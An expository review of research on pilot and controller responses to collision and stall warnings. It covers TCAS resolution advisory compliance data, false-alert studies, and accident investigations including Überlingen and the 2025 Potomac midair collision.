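| Response | Encounters | Average vertical separation | Smallest |
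|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 459 ft | 327 ft |
| Weak | 3 | 336 ft | 76 ft |
| None | 26 | 281 ft | 24 ft |
| Opposite | 2 | 99 ft | 69 ft |

The order is as expected, but Level off commands showed no such pattern. The aircraft can reach their closest point long after a Level off command, when their separation may have little to do with how the pilot responded.

Michalski and Drozdowski write that these results confirm the safety benefit of compliance, but accept that there were too few close encounters for statistically significant conclusions. The crews also weren't assigned to respond or not. A crew that could see the other aircraft passing half a mile to the side might have had little reason to climb, and two aircraft 24 feet apart in height were not necessarily about to collide. Simulations and the geometry of the manoeuvre are stronger evidence for obeying RAs than these 38 encounters.

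### What a low compliance rate leaves open

The radar updates an aircraft's track only about every four seconds, and its software smooths the altitude to give controllers a steady picture. Flight recorders would give better data, but airlines use them to check their own crews and rarely share the results.

Even perfect altitude data would not explain why a crew failed to comply. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons and recommend separate research on them. A pilot who didn't climb may have distrusted TCAS, but may also have been following a controller's instruction, watching the other aircraft, turning away from it, or handling the controls too gently. On radar, some of the simulator pilots who avoided a real threat in their own way would have looked the same as pilots who thought the RA was false.

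The compliance rate also leaves out crews who could not receive an RA. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, TCAS was out of service for more than five minutes on 1,715 (1.4%). On another 696 (0.6%), it spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no RAs. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that most of these crews had selected that mode by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because the traffic display continues to work normally.

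When EUROCONTROL published its first results, international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend of non-compliance alarming, according to FlightGlobal. The reference article *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, last revised in March 2025, still uses this set of flights.

### A more lenient test in the United States

Londner and Moss used a much larger sample of 80,955 encounters, recorded by radars around large American airports from 2008 to 2016, in which the first RA was a command to climb or descend. Their test of compliance was easier to pass, because the aircraft only had to reach 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the commanded rate was 1,500.

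On this test, crews complied with 56% of the RAs. Method B gives only 31% for the same two commands in Europe, but its criteria are stricter. If every European response in the right direction counted, whether correct, weak or excessive, the rate would be 73%. The tests still wouldn't match exactly, so we can't tell from these figures which crews were more obedient. Londner and Moss also cite an older European estimate of 59% for climb and descend commands, and much of the gap between that and EUROCONTROL's figures may also come from the choice of test.

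Comparisons within the American data are more useful, because the test stays the same:

| Encounters | Share that complied |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| Outside parallel approaches | 62% |
| Outside parallel approaches, RA reversed the aircraft's direction | 47% |
| On parallel approaches | 45% |
| On parallel approaches, RA reversed the aircraft's direction | 7% |

Nearly all the RAs in the last row were commands to climb, issued to descending aircraft that would have had to abandon their landings to comply. Londner and Moss consider the low rate reasonable because TCAS often gives unnecessary alerts on parallel approaches, abandoning a landing is disruptive, and the pilots can often see the other aircraft. Pilots in the parallel-approach simulator complied 59% of the time by a stricter standard, but they had no outside view and no passengers.

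Pilots also complied less often when the aircraft were closer together horizontally at the time of the RA, even away from parallel runways. Londner and Moss suggest that pilots are more likely to see each other in these encounters, which tend to involve slower aircraft at lower altitudes. Seeing the other aircraft may therefore affect compliance more around American airports than it seems to at cruising altitude in Europe.

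Outside parallel approaches, the crews who did not comply with a resolution advisory (RA) passed about 500 or 1,000 feet above or below the other aircraft unusually often. These are the standard vertical separations in American airspace. Many of these crews, and the aircraft they passed, were probably flying where their controllers expected them to be.

### Which advisories were a nuisance

In *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, Olszta and Olson (2011) of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory examined how often normal traffic sets off an RA. They used 36,689 RAs from the airspace around Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Dallas and the cities of southern California in 2008 and 2009.

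Controllers in the United States keep aircraft flying under instrument rules 1,000 feet apart vertically. They allow 500 feet between one of these and an aircraft flying under visual rules in clear weather. But TCAS treats any vertical distance under 600 feet as too close, and its threshold is higher still at high altitude. Two aircraft can therefore fly level 500 feet apart, as the rules allow, and set off an RA if they come close enough horizontally. Olszta and Olson linked about 66% of the RAs to 500-foot spacing and another 7% to aircraft levelling off 1,000 feet from other traffic.

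The International Civil Aviation Organization calls a resolution advisory (RA) unnecessary if the system worked to specification but there was no risk of collision. By that definition, nearly three-quarters of these RAs may have been unnecessary. However, only 15% of the RAs in encounters with normal spacing were commands to climb or descend. When both aircraft were level and 500 feet apart, 90% of the RAs were instructions only to avoid changing height.

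Olszta and Olson conclude that TCAS was mostly working as its designers intended. If one of two aircraft 500 feet apart suddenly climbs or descends, the other crew has very little time to react, so a reminder to stay level could be valuable. They warn that any change meant to reduce the number of these resolution advisories could also reduce safety.

In Olszta and Olson's results, most of the unnecessary RAs required no manoeuvre, whereas the American and European compliance rates cover only RAs that required one. Climb and descend commands made up about 35% of all RAs, and those issued in normally spaced traffic made up about 11%, so very roughly a third of these commands came when the spacing was normal. These results also complicate the idea that pilots disobey RAs because most RAs are a nuisance.

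Pilots could still learn from the harmless RAs to take the serious ones less seriously. The laboratory's records can't show whether this happens. To protect the crews' privacy, its staff remove the aircraft's identity and the day of the month, so no one can use the records to follow a pilot from a series of needless RAs to the next one that matters.

Unnecessary RAs were also unevenly distributed among operators. Business jets received 38% of the RAs linked to 500-foot spacing and major airlines 26%, although in an earlier comparison the two groups had received similar shares of all RAs. Business jets spend more time in airspace where they meet light aircraft flying under visual rules. If this is also true in Europe, it could partly explain why business crews had a poorer record in the EUROCONTROL study, alongside any difference in training.

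### Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested the cry-wolf effect more directly by analysing 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres that handle aircraft en route between airports. They used radar tracks to determine whether each alert was true or false and whether an aircraft then changed course or height, which they took as the controller's response.

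Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, but the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, which is usually the right decision when an alert is false. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at these centres responded more slowly. If false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the system, at least one of these effects should have appeared.

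They also found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. A controller watches the traffic continuously and may have seen the conflict coming, so false alerts have less opportunity to do harm. A pilot who hears an RA has usually had only a few seconds' warning from a traffic advisory and knows much less about the surrounding traffic.

Conflicts that were harder to visualise were an exception, as controllers relied more on the system to warn them but complied less once it did. The simulator experiments suggested that people overrule an alert when they have already formed their own view of the hazard. But these controllers seem to have complied less when forming a view was difficult, perhaps because they needed time to work out what the alert was about. Whatever the reason, an alert that also showed the predicted paths might help. Wickens and colleagues recommend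 adapting the system to such conflicts.

The absence of a cry-wolf effect is less certain than the number of alerts suggests. The comparison depends on differences between centres, and *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the same research, reports only five centres. A modest effect could easily go unnoticed in so small a sample. Also, about half the alerts were true, a much better record than many warning systems achieve. Students in the gauge experiment dismissed most false alarms from an aid with a similar record, but they could check the gauge and didn't have to keep real aircraft apart.

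Other estimates of the false alert rate are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en route conflict alerts in the United States were nuisance alerts, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based these estimates partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded. This is a reasonable way to find alerts that controllers consider unnecessary, but it can't show whether they ignore true alerts, because an ignored true alert could be counted as a nuisance alert.

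*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period at one control centre in West Africa and judged 313 of them false. Two true alerts are too few to show how controllers there respond to real conflicts, and the American result can't be applied to a system this unreliable. Under the decision rule, these controllers should still check every alert, because looking at two altitudes takes very little effort and a collision would be far worse. But with about one alert a day, a controller who checked them all would find a real conflict only about twice a year.

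## Accident investigations of warnings overruled, obeyed and missed

Radar records show what large numbers of crews did after an alert, but seldom why. After a serious accident, investigators can usually find out more from cockpit voice recordings, flight data, the controllers' radio tapes and interviews with any survivors. They can often time each alert and reply to the second. But they study a flight this closely only when something has gone wrong, so their reports cannot show how often other crews made the same choices safely.

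### Two contradictory orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich. The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its report of 2004:

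| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | TCAS gives both crews a traffic advisory. |
| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry, because of crossing traffic. |
| 36 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obey. |
| 29 s | The controller repeats his order to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it. |
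| 22 s | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 s | The Boeing's crew tell the controller that they are descending on a TCAS command. |
| 8 s | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet. All 71 people die. |

The Tupolev's crew knew the hazard was real. They had noticed the Boeing on their traffic display well before the first alert, and one of them had reported seeing it. They had to decide which of two conflicting orders to follow. The controller had told them to descend, and the aircraft was already starting down when TCAS commanded a climb seven seconds after his order. The copilot, who had given up his usual seat to an instructor that night, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down.

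When the controller repeated the order, he also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right. It was at their ten o'clock, to the left. A crew watching one aircraft on the left could reasonably have wondered whether there was another on the right that they couldn't see.

The BFU found that the Tupolev's flight manual treated looking out for other aircraft and following controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, with TCAS as an additional aid. Other documents told pilots not to manoeuvre against a resolution advisory (RA). The BFU called the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and international rules have since made clear that the RA takes priority.

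The Zurich controller knew less than either crew. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and a delayed Airbus on its way to Friedrichshafen had taken up much of his attention. Maintenance that night had made the visual part of his conflict alert and the main telephone line unavailable. The audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. In Karlsruhe, a controller whose conflict alert had warned him about two minutes before the collision tried several times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. TCAS commands did not appear on the Zurich controller's screen. He evidently believed that his order had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus, and he probably never took in the Boeing crew's radio call.

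Either order would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had acted on the same one. Under the standard pilot model, a crew that responds to an RA 36 seconds before the closest point gains about 735 feet of vertical separation, so if both crews had obeyed TCAS, they would have passed very roughly 1,470 feet apart. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent alone would also have separated them. A pilot choosing between a controller and TCAS therefore has to consider what the other crew will do, as well as which source is more accurate. The other crew may be receiving a complementary command from TCAS, but they may not know what the controller has said or that the first crew is following it.

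### The last two minutes over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a controller at Washington's Reagan National Airport was also working two positions, one for airliners and one for helicopters. A regional jet, American Airlines flight 5342, was approaching from the south with 64 people on board. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River on a published helicopter route.

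The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1. They had to turn right, away from the line of aircraft approaching runway 1, and then curve left across the river and the helicopter route. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States, and the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives this sequence:

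| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 s | The controller tells the helicopter crew about a jet south of the Wilson Bridge, "circling" to runway 33. The word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's recording. The instructor pilot reports the traffic in sight and asks to keep clear of it by eye, which the controller approves. |
| 26 s | A conflict alert starts in the tower. |
| 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
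| 19 s | TCAS gives the jet's crew a traffic advisory. The aircraft are about one nautical mile apart. |
| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. A helicopter pilot presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocks most of the message. |
| 15 s | The instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight and asks to keep clear by eye. The controller approves. |
| 6 s | The instructor pilot asks the pilot flying to move left. |
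| 1 s | The jet's crew react. |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide about 280 feet above the river. All 67 people die. |

### What the helicopter crew probably saw

When the controller first mentioned the jet, it was 6.5 nautical miles from the helicopter and one of five aircraft approaching in the dark from the south. Through night-vision goggles, the five aircraft would have looked like tightly clustered points of light near the horizon. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy's testimony to Congress as the board's chair, reproduces the report's analysis and describes a test in which investigators looked at similar traffic through goggles. They could see aircraft more than 16 miles away but found it hard to tell which was closest to the bridge.

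The instructor pilot answered almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight. The NTSB concludes that he had not positively identified the jet and probably picked out the wrong aircraft. It also suggests that his reply was automatic. These explanations differ slightly, because a pilot who answers from habit may not have picked out any aircraft. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it.

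The instructor pilot's last instruction is better evidence of what he believed. He asked the other pilot to "come left" and added, "I think that's why he's asking". Moving left would have taken the helicopter away from aircraft landing on runway 1, but the jet was coming from the left. Only 5–7% of the aircraft that arrived from the south in the previous year had landed on runway 33, and some Army pilots who used the route had never encountered one that did. Without the word "circling", the instructor pilot would have had to work out the jet's path from the runway number while coaching the other pilot in a gusty wind.

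By the last 30 seconds, the jet was outside his goggles' field of view unless he turned his head to the left. It was also on a collision course, so its lights would hardly have moved against the lights of the city. The controller's question did not include where to look.

The helicopter carried no TCAS. An application on the crew's tablets could have warned them of the jet 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots rarely watched their tablets on this low-level route, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

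### Why the controller did not issue a safety alert

FAA rules require a controller who sees two aircraft dangerously close to issue a *safety alert*, which tells the pilot where the other aircraft is, gives an alternative course if possible, and ends with the word "immediately". The NTSB concludes that a safety alert to either crew could have averted the collision. Instead, the controller asked the helicopter crew a question and then gave them an instruction without the jet's position. He never told the jet's crew about the helicopter.

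The controller spoke to the helicopter crew about six seconds after the alert began, and part of that delay came from an exchange with another helicopter. He told investigators that he had noticed the problem during his own scan and that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. So he probably thought the alert was valid but expected the crew, who were best placed to avoid the jet, to deal with the danger. They had already said that they could see the jet, and crews who said so had nearly always kept clear. When he asked again, they gave the same answer, and nothing in the tower could show him that it was mistaken.

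Workload probably made the controller more inclined to ask "Do you have the jet in sight?", which requires almost no thought, than to issue a safety alert, which requires working out a direction, a distance and a manoeuvre. In the last two minutes, up to 12 aircraft were on his frequencies, and he and their crews made 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds. Just before the alert, he had been speaking to the crew of a medical helicopter about 16 miles to the west.

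The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" about 10 to 15 minutes earlier and had considered asking for a second controller, but the load eased when a helicopter left. The NZ Herald's *Crash probe* reports that a captain who had landed shortly before the accident also thought the controller seemed overloaded. Both men said this after the crash, which may have affected their memories. The transmission and aircraft counts don't depend on memory, but they measure only how much the controller had to do, not what he was thinking.

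The NTSB concludes that having one controller handle both aeroplanes and helicopters increased his workload and reduced his situation awareness. Enough staff were on duty to separate the two positions. If they had been separated, one controller would have had seven aeroplanes and another five helicopters about 90 seconds before the collision. The NTSB says only that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a better and earlier warning, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Some of the tower's controllers preferred the combined position because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague.

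Two other people in the tower could have intervened. The assistant controller was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert. The supervisor, who had been at his post for more than two hours, did not remember hearing it.

### Alerts earlier that evening

A conflict alert is audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. There may have been fewer than 18 alerts, since one alert can continue through several transmissions. Controllers told the NTSB that alerts were common at the airport and often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after the controllers had dealt with the problem.

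The system uses three methods to detect conflicts, some based on where the aircraft are predicted to go and others on where they are now. All three give the controller the same sound and the same flashing letters, so the alert for the jet and the helicopter gave no sign that it was more serious than the earlier ones.

Wilson's presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), listed desensitisation to conflict alerts as a concern. The NTSB's analysis cites an estimate that 81–87% of these alerts are nuisance alerts. Their frequency may have made the controller less inclined to treat this one as an emergency. But he responded within about six seconds, so the accident is weak evidence that he had learned to ignore them. The helicopter crew's assurances explain his mild response at least as well as desensitisation does.

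### Why the jet received no resolution advisory

TCAS gives no resolution advisories (RAs) to an aircraft descending below 900 feet above the ground, according to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), an earlier report on the same accident. Below 400 feet it also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud. The jet was at 448 feet when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic", so it was too low for an RA and less than 50 feet above the cutoff for spoken traffic advisories.

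The traffic advisory came 19 seconds before the collision, and neither pilot mentioned it. Their airline instructed its pilots to look for the other aircraft and not to manoeuvre on an advisory alone. The captain was turning the jet by hand to line up with the runway. The first officer had to monitor the approach and an airliner taking off on runway 1, which would cross their path. If he had glanced at the traffic display, he would have seen a symbol showing the helicopter one nautical mile ahead and 200 feet below. But the helicopter would have been hard to distinguish from the city lights through the windscreen for the first nine seconds after the advisory.

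What the jet's pilots heard on the radio may also have reassured them. They could hear the controller but not the helicopter crew, who were on a different frequency. A second before the advisory, the controller began asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. He then told them to pass behind it and approved their request to stay clear of it visually. If the jet's pilots were listening, this would have suggested that the helicopter crew had seen them. The NTSB does not claim to know whether they were listening, because they did not mention the calls to each other.

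Many of the airline's pilots did not know the height below which TCAS stops giving RAs. A pilot who didn't know this could easily take the lack of a command to mean that the situation wasn't urgent. Experience with TCAS in cruise would not correct this mistake of *reliance*, because in cruise the lack of a command is rightly reassuring. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer collision avoidance system modified to work at lower heights did command a manoeuvre.

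### The Army's account

The Army finished its own investigation in May 2026, and its findings became public in October. They largely agree with the NTSB's but emphasise different factors. The Los Angeles Times' *Army identifies systemic failures behind D.C. midair collision* (2026) reports that the general who wrote the report found failures at every layer of protection but called two broken radio transmissions the "most salient contributing factor". The general's report also emphasised that the tower controller could have prevented the crash.

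In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blames the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failing to act on evidence of the danger. It also blames the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to keep aircraft apart by eye, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the tower's overload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. The helicopter was above the route's 200-foot limit, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low.

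Poor reception removed "circling" from the first radio message, but the helicopter's own crew blocked "pass behind" in the second by pressing the transmit switch. No one can know what the missing words would have changed. The NTSB says that "circling" would "possibly" have helped the instructor pilot anticipate the jet's path. "Pass behind" might have revealed that he was watching the wrong aircraft, but he would have had only about 15 seconds to find the right one.

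The Army also criticised the controllers for non-standard language and incomplete traffic advisories, according to Military Times' *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision* (2026). The NTSB judged that the first advisory to the helicopter followed the rules. It criticised only what came later and the fact that the jet's crew never received an advisory. Ryan (2026), in *Army Report IDs Failures in DCA Midair Collision*, reports that the Army also found weaknesses in pilot training and in its own tracking of near misses.

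The disagreement about emphasis affects which remedy to choose. Better radios would have given this crew a better chance of understanding the warning, while moving the route would also have protected crews who misunderstood it. Even a helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the eastern shore would have passed only about 75 feet below an aircraft on the normal path to runway 33.

### A false stall warning obeyed

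On 30 July 1992, TWA flight 843, a Lockheed TriStar with 292 people on board, took off from Kennedy airport in New York. As it left the ground, the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to lose lift in a stall. The first officer, who was flying, believed the warning and handed control to the captain, who decided to put the aircraft back on the runway.

The aircraft had been in the air for about six seconds. Heavy with fuel, it landed hard, and the captain steered it off the runway because he could not stop in the distance left. Fire destroyed the aircraft, but everyone escaped.

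In its 1993 report, the NTSB found that the warning was false, triggered by a faulty sensor, and that the aircraft could have climbed away normally. The NTSB blamed a design that allowed the fault to go undetected, the airline's failure to correct a recurring defect, and poor coordination between the two pilots.

In Mosier's simulator experiment, pilots had time to check other instruments before they shut down an engine. This crew had almost no time, and they used part of it to change who was flying. The captain took over just after his colleague had described the aircraft as stalling. The colleague had believed the same false warning that the captain received, so this opinion was not independent evidence of a stall.

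The correct response to a real stall warning just after take-off is to apply full power and lower the nose slightly. That would have been fairly safe whether the warning was true or false. Landing again was dangerous in both cases, because the aircraft was heavy and much of the runway was behind it. Pilots who have no time to judge a warning can still do well if they have practised a response that works either way.

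### A storm closer than the picture showed

Some crews end up in danger because they have no reason to doubt the information they see. On 25 March 2010, a medical helicopter was returning to its base at Brownsville, Tennessee, after delivering a patient. The pilot had told a colleague by telephone that he had about 18 minutes to beat an approaching storm. The helicopter crashed in severe weather a few miles from the base, killing the pilot and two nurses.

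The NTSB cited the accident in a 2012 safety alert about radar images sent to the cockpit. The image available to the pilot was labeled as about one minute old and showed the severe weather about seven miles from his base. The radar data were actually about five minutes old, and the storm was already crossing the base. Nobody on board survived, so any claim that he relied on the image is an inference. He had also decided before takeoff to race the storm, so a correct label might not have saved him.

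The label is misleading because it shows the time since the provider merged the radar scans, each of which had already taken several minutes. The NTSB warned that in extreme cases the oldest data in an image can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the label indicates. A storm moving at 40 knots travels 10 to 13 nautical miles in that time.

A pilot who believes the image is one minute old has little reason to allow for the storm's movement, and may use the image to steer toward a gap that has since closed. The NTSB warned that even small differences in age can matter when the weather or the aircraft is moving fast. It didn't tell pilots to stop using the images, which remain useful for planning a wide detour long before reaching a storm.

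### The encounters nobody investigated

Investigators start with a crash and work back to the decisions that preceded it. They can learn that a pilot misidentified an aircraft before a collision, but not how often a misidentification leads to one. For that, they would also need to count the flights on which a pilot made the same mistake and no collision followed.

The NTSB's figures for Reagan National show how large the missing group may be. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of these encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. None of the encounters ended in a collision. Nobody knows how often the helicopter pilot was watching the wrong aircraft, or how often a controller heard an alert and resolved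 it by asking a question.

In January 2001, a controller in Japan confused two flights and told a Japan Airlines crew to descend when TCAS was telling them to climb. They descended, while another Japan Airlines aircraft was descending on its own TCAS command. The two aircraft narrowly missed each other after a violent last-second manoeuvre that injured about 100 people. The crews in the Überlingen collision made much the same choices, so the difference in outcome cannot measure how good those choices were. Crews who obeyed TCAS against a controller and passed safely are even less likely to appear in an accident report.

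Knowing the outcome also makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. The NTSB says the Washington controller should have issued safety alerts to both crews. The rules support this, and one unnecessary message does little harm. But the investigators knew which of the evening's alerts preceded a crash. A controller who responded to every similar alert by issuing full safety alerts would spend more time talking and might miss something else. To judge that policy, researchers would need records of what happened after the other alerts, including those that controllers resolved with a quick question.

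### Two investigations still open

In two cases from 2026, the best-documented warnings came from colleagues. In January, an Airbus A320neo flying from Lisbon descended too early on approach to Prague and came within 300 metres of the ground before the captain climbed. The Slovak news site Topky.sk, citing the Czech outlet Novinky.cz, reports that he had not responded to at least four warnings, two from the first officer and two from controllers. He apparently believed he was about 13 kilometres closer to the airport than he was.

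The investigators said the aircraft's systems were working properly, but Topky.sk does not mention whether an automated terrain warning sounded, so the case can't yet be counted as a pilot overruling an automated warning. The crew failed to preserve the cockpit voice recording, which leaves the investigators more dependent on the pilots' memories. The investigators planned to publish a final report later in 2026.

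In September, a Boeing 767 cargo aircraft ran off the end of a runway in Miami and hit a van, killing five people. The Associated Press, using early NTSB data, reports that one pilot warned the other for nearly two minutes, before and after touchdown, that they were going too fast. The other never gave a consistent reply. The aircraft also gave automated warnings about the rate of descent and approaching terrain.

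The NTSB has so far released only a summary of the voice recording, so it isn't yet clear whether the pilot at the controls failed to hear the warnings, heard them and disagreed, or was already trying to act on them. Outside experts quickly suggested that this pilot had been too absorbed in the landing to respond, or that the other had been too junior to insist, and either is possible. Investigators interviewed both pilots, who survived, and will publish the full transcript later.

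## What pilots and controllers say about conflicting information

Accident investigators question only the few crews whose flights went badly wrong. Surveys and interviews also include pilots who overruled a warning and landed safely, and they can record details that radar tracks don't show, such as which source a pilot believed. However, researchers usually have no evidence beyond the pilot's own account.

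### The trusted source and the more alarming one

Meredith Carroll's research group at the Florida Institute of Technology began with long interviews of seven airline pilots, three corporate pilots and three private pilots (Carroll, Wilt and colleagues, 2019, *Examining Pilot Decision Making in Information-Rich Cockpits*). Nine of the 13 said they had met conflicting information in the cockpit, but all 13 remembered a case when asked about weather, traffic and navigation separately. Carroll and colleagues suggest that pilots reconcile their sources so routinely that they don't think of a disagreement as a problem.

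Ten pilots described conflicting information about weather, ten about traffic and two about navigation. In the weather cases, the conflict was usually between the aircraft's own radar and a controller, a ground radar image or a second onboard radar, and pilots mostly trusted their own radar. In the traffic cases, it was usually between TCAS and the controller, and pilots trusted the two equally.

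Their reasons for trusting a source differed from their reasons for acting on one:

| Why pilots trusted or distrusted a source | Times given | Why pilots acted on a source | Times given |
|---|---|---|---|
| How recent its information was | 16 | It showed the greater hazard | 16 |
| Reliability | 13 | The pilot trusted it most | 8 |
| Knowledge of its strengths and weaknesses | 11 | Training | 4 |
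| Accuracy | 10 | Certification | 3 |
| Past experience with it | 5 | It called for immediate action | 2 |
| Not knowing how it gets its information | 5 | Experience with it, or a requirement to use it | 1 each |

The paper labels these figures as numbers of pilots, but 16 is more than the 13 pilots interviewed, so the figures must be counts of reasons given across all 22 conflicts.

Pilots can act on a source they trust less without being inconsistent. In the earlier storm example, the crew should turn if the chance of a storm is above about 2%. A pilot who is 95% sure that the radar is right to show no storm still has a 5% chance that the other image is right, which is enough to justify turning.

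The group then surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots online. According to *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts*, weather conflicts were the most common, typically between a certified panel instrument and an uncertified tablet application. Most pilots trusted the certified source and acted on it. Besides trust, they said they acted on it because they were trained and required to use it and because it showed the more hazardous situation.

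When all these reasons favour the same source, a pilot's answer cannot show which one determined the choice. Cases in which the trusted source showed the smaller danger would be more informative, but the published totals do not separate them. In the interviews, pilots cited the greater hazard twice as often as trust, which gives some support to the model of Pittorie and colleagues, in which danger comes before trust. But pilots may also have cited hazard more often because they like to remember themselves as cautious.

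How much pilots say they trust a tool is also a poor guide to how much they use it. The simulator study *Factors Influencing Pilot Trust in Electronic Flight Bag Information* (Pittorie, Rebensky and colleagues, 2021) found that pilots who used a tablet more often had less trust in its information. Frequent users may have seen more of its faults, or their airlines may have given them little choice about using it.

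### Why pilots did not follow a resolution advisory

Before 2017, estimates of how often crews fail to follow a resolution advisory (RA) ranged from 1% to 35%. EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed pilots, and EUROCONTROL reported the results in *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017). Of the 3,800 pilots who responded, 1,387 had experienced an RA in the previous five years. Of the 1,321 who went on to the next questions, 194 (15%) had been involved in at least one RA that was impossible to follow or that the crew did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from the answers that crews fail to follow about 11% of RAs.

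Pilots gave 131 reasons:

| Reason | Answers |
|---|---|
| The crew saw or visually avoided the other aircraft | 59 (45%) |
| The RA ended before they could respond | 20 (15%) |
| The ground was too close | 14 (11%) |
| The pilot did not trust the RA | 6 (5%) |
| Parallel approaches or closely spaced runways | 6 (5%) |
| The controller gave a contradictory instruction | 5 (4%) |
| They heard the other pilot responding | 4 (3%) |
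| Other | 17 (13%) |

Few pilots said that they distrusted TCAS. Far more believed that they could see the danger and deal with it themselves.

EUROCONTROL considers about 38% of the reasons possibly legitimate. That figure must include the six pilots who did not trust the RA, apparently counted as RAs "deemed to be" false or incorrect. A pilot's belief that an RA is false is weak evidence that it is, but reclassifying these six answers would lower the figure only to 34%. EUROCONTROL treats all 59 sightings as invalid reasons because international rules require pilots to follow an RA unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Some of these pilots may have been flying under United States guidance, which is more permissive about sightings.

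A crew can see the right aircraft and still misjudge its path, as happened in one of EUROCONTROL's cases. A business jet was descending to land when TCAS commanded a climb because of a light Cessna ahead. The crew had seen the Cessna and continued down, without realising that it was descending too. Thirteen seconds later, TCAS reversed its command to a descent. The aircraft passed 0.2 nautical miles apart at the same height. EUROCONTROL calculates that obeying the first command would have put more than 250 feet between them.

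In another case, a Boeing 777 was descending towards 4,000 feet as a Cessna Citation climbed from below. The 777's crew received a TCAS instruction to descend through the Citation's altitude. The captain saw the Citation on the traffic display, worried that descending would bring the aircraft closer together, and levelled off. The two aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. The captain had relied on the Citation's current position, while the TCAS instruction was based on its projected position. In a survey, he could have explained his decision honestly without knowing why it was wrong.

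Sightings mattered most near the ground. Of the RAs that crews did not follow, 46% occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. Above 20,000 feet, only six pilots gave a sighting as the reason, the same number who said the RA had ended too soon. This agrees with the radar evidence that sightings cannot explain most failures to follow RAs at cruising altitude.

### Weak responses that pilots don't report

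The survey estimate of 11% is far below the 45% of responses that Michalski and Drozdowski scored as incorrect in European radar data under Method B, their fairer test. Pilots also told EUROCONTROL what they had done instead of following the RA, so it is possible to calculate where the two sets of figures differ:

| Response to the RA | Survey estimate, share of all RAs | Radar, share of scored RAs |
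|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% |
| Too weak | 4% | 31% |
| Excessive | 1% | 4% |
| Opposite | 1% | 1% |

Most of the gap comes from weak responses. Many pilots who climbed too gently probably believed that they had obeyed. If pilots were mainly hiding their failures, they would probably have hidden ignored RAs at least as often, since ignoring an RA is a more serious breach. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered more countries and more types of RA, and the radar study scored crews after eight seconds, when some had not finished responding. But these differences would have to be very large to explain an eightfold gap.

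Unnoticed weak responses could also explain why EUROCONTROL found that the type of RA made no difference to whether pilots said they followed it. Climb commands made up 34% of the RAs that pilots said they followed and 34% of those they said they did not. On radar, however, crews responded much worse to commands to climb or descend than to commands to level off.

### Training, memory and who answered

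In *TCAS RA not followed*, a presentation of the same survey, Blajev and Drozdowski report that 75% of pilots describing an RA they had followed had received TCAS training in the previous six months, compared with 64% of those describing one they had not followed. This second group was also more likely to know in advance that a simulator exercise would include an RA (58% against 46%).

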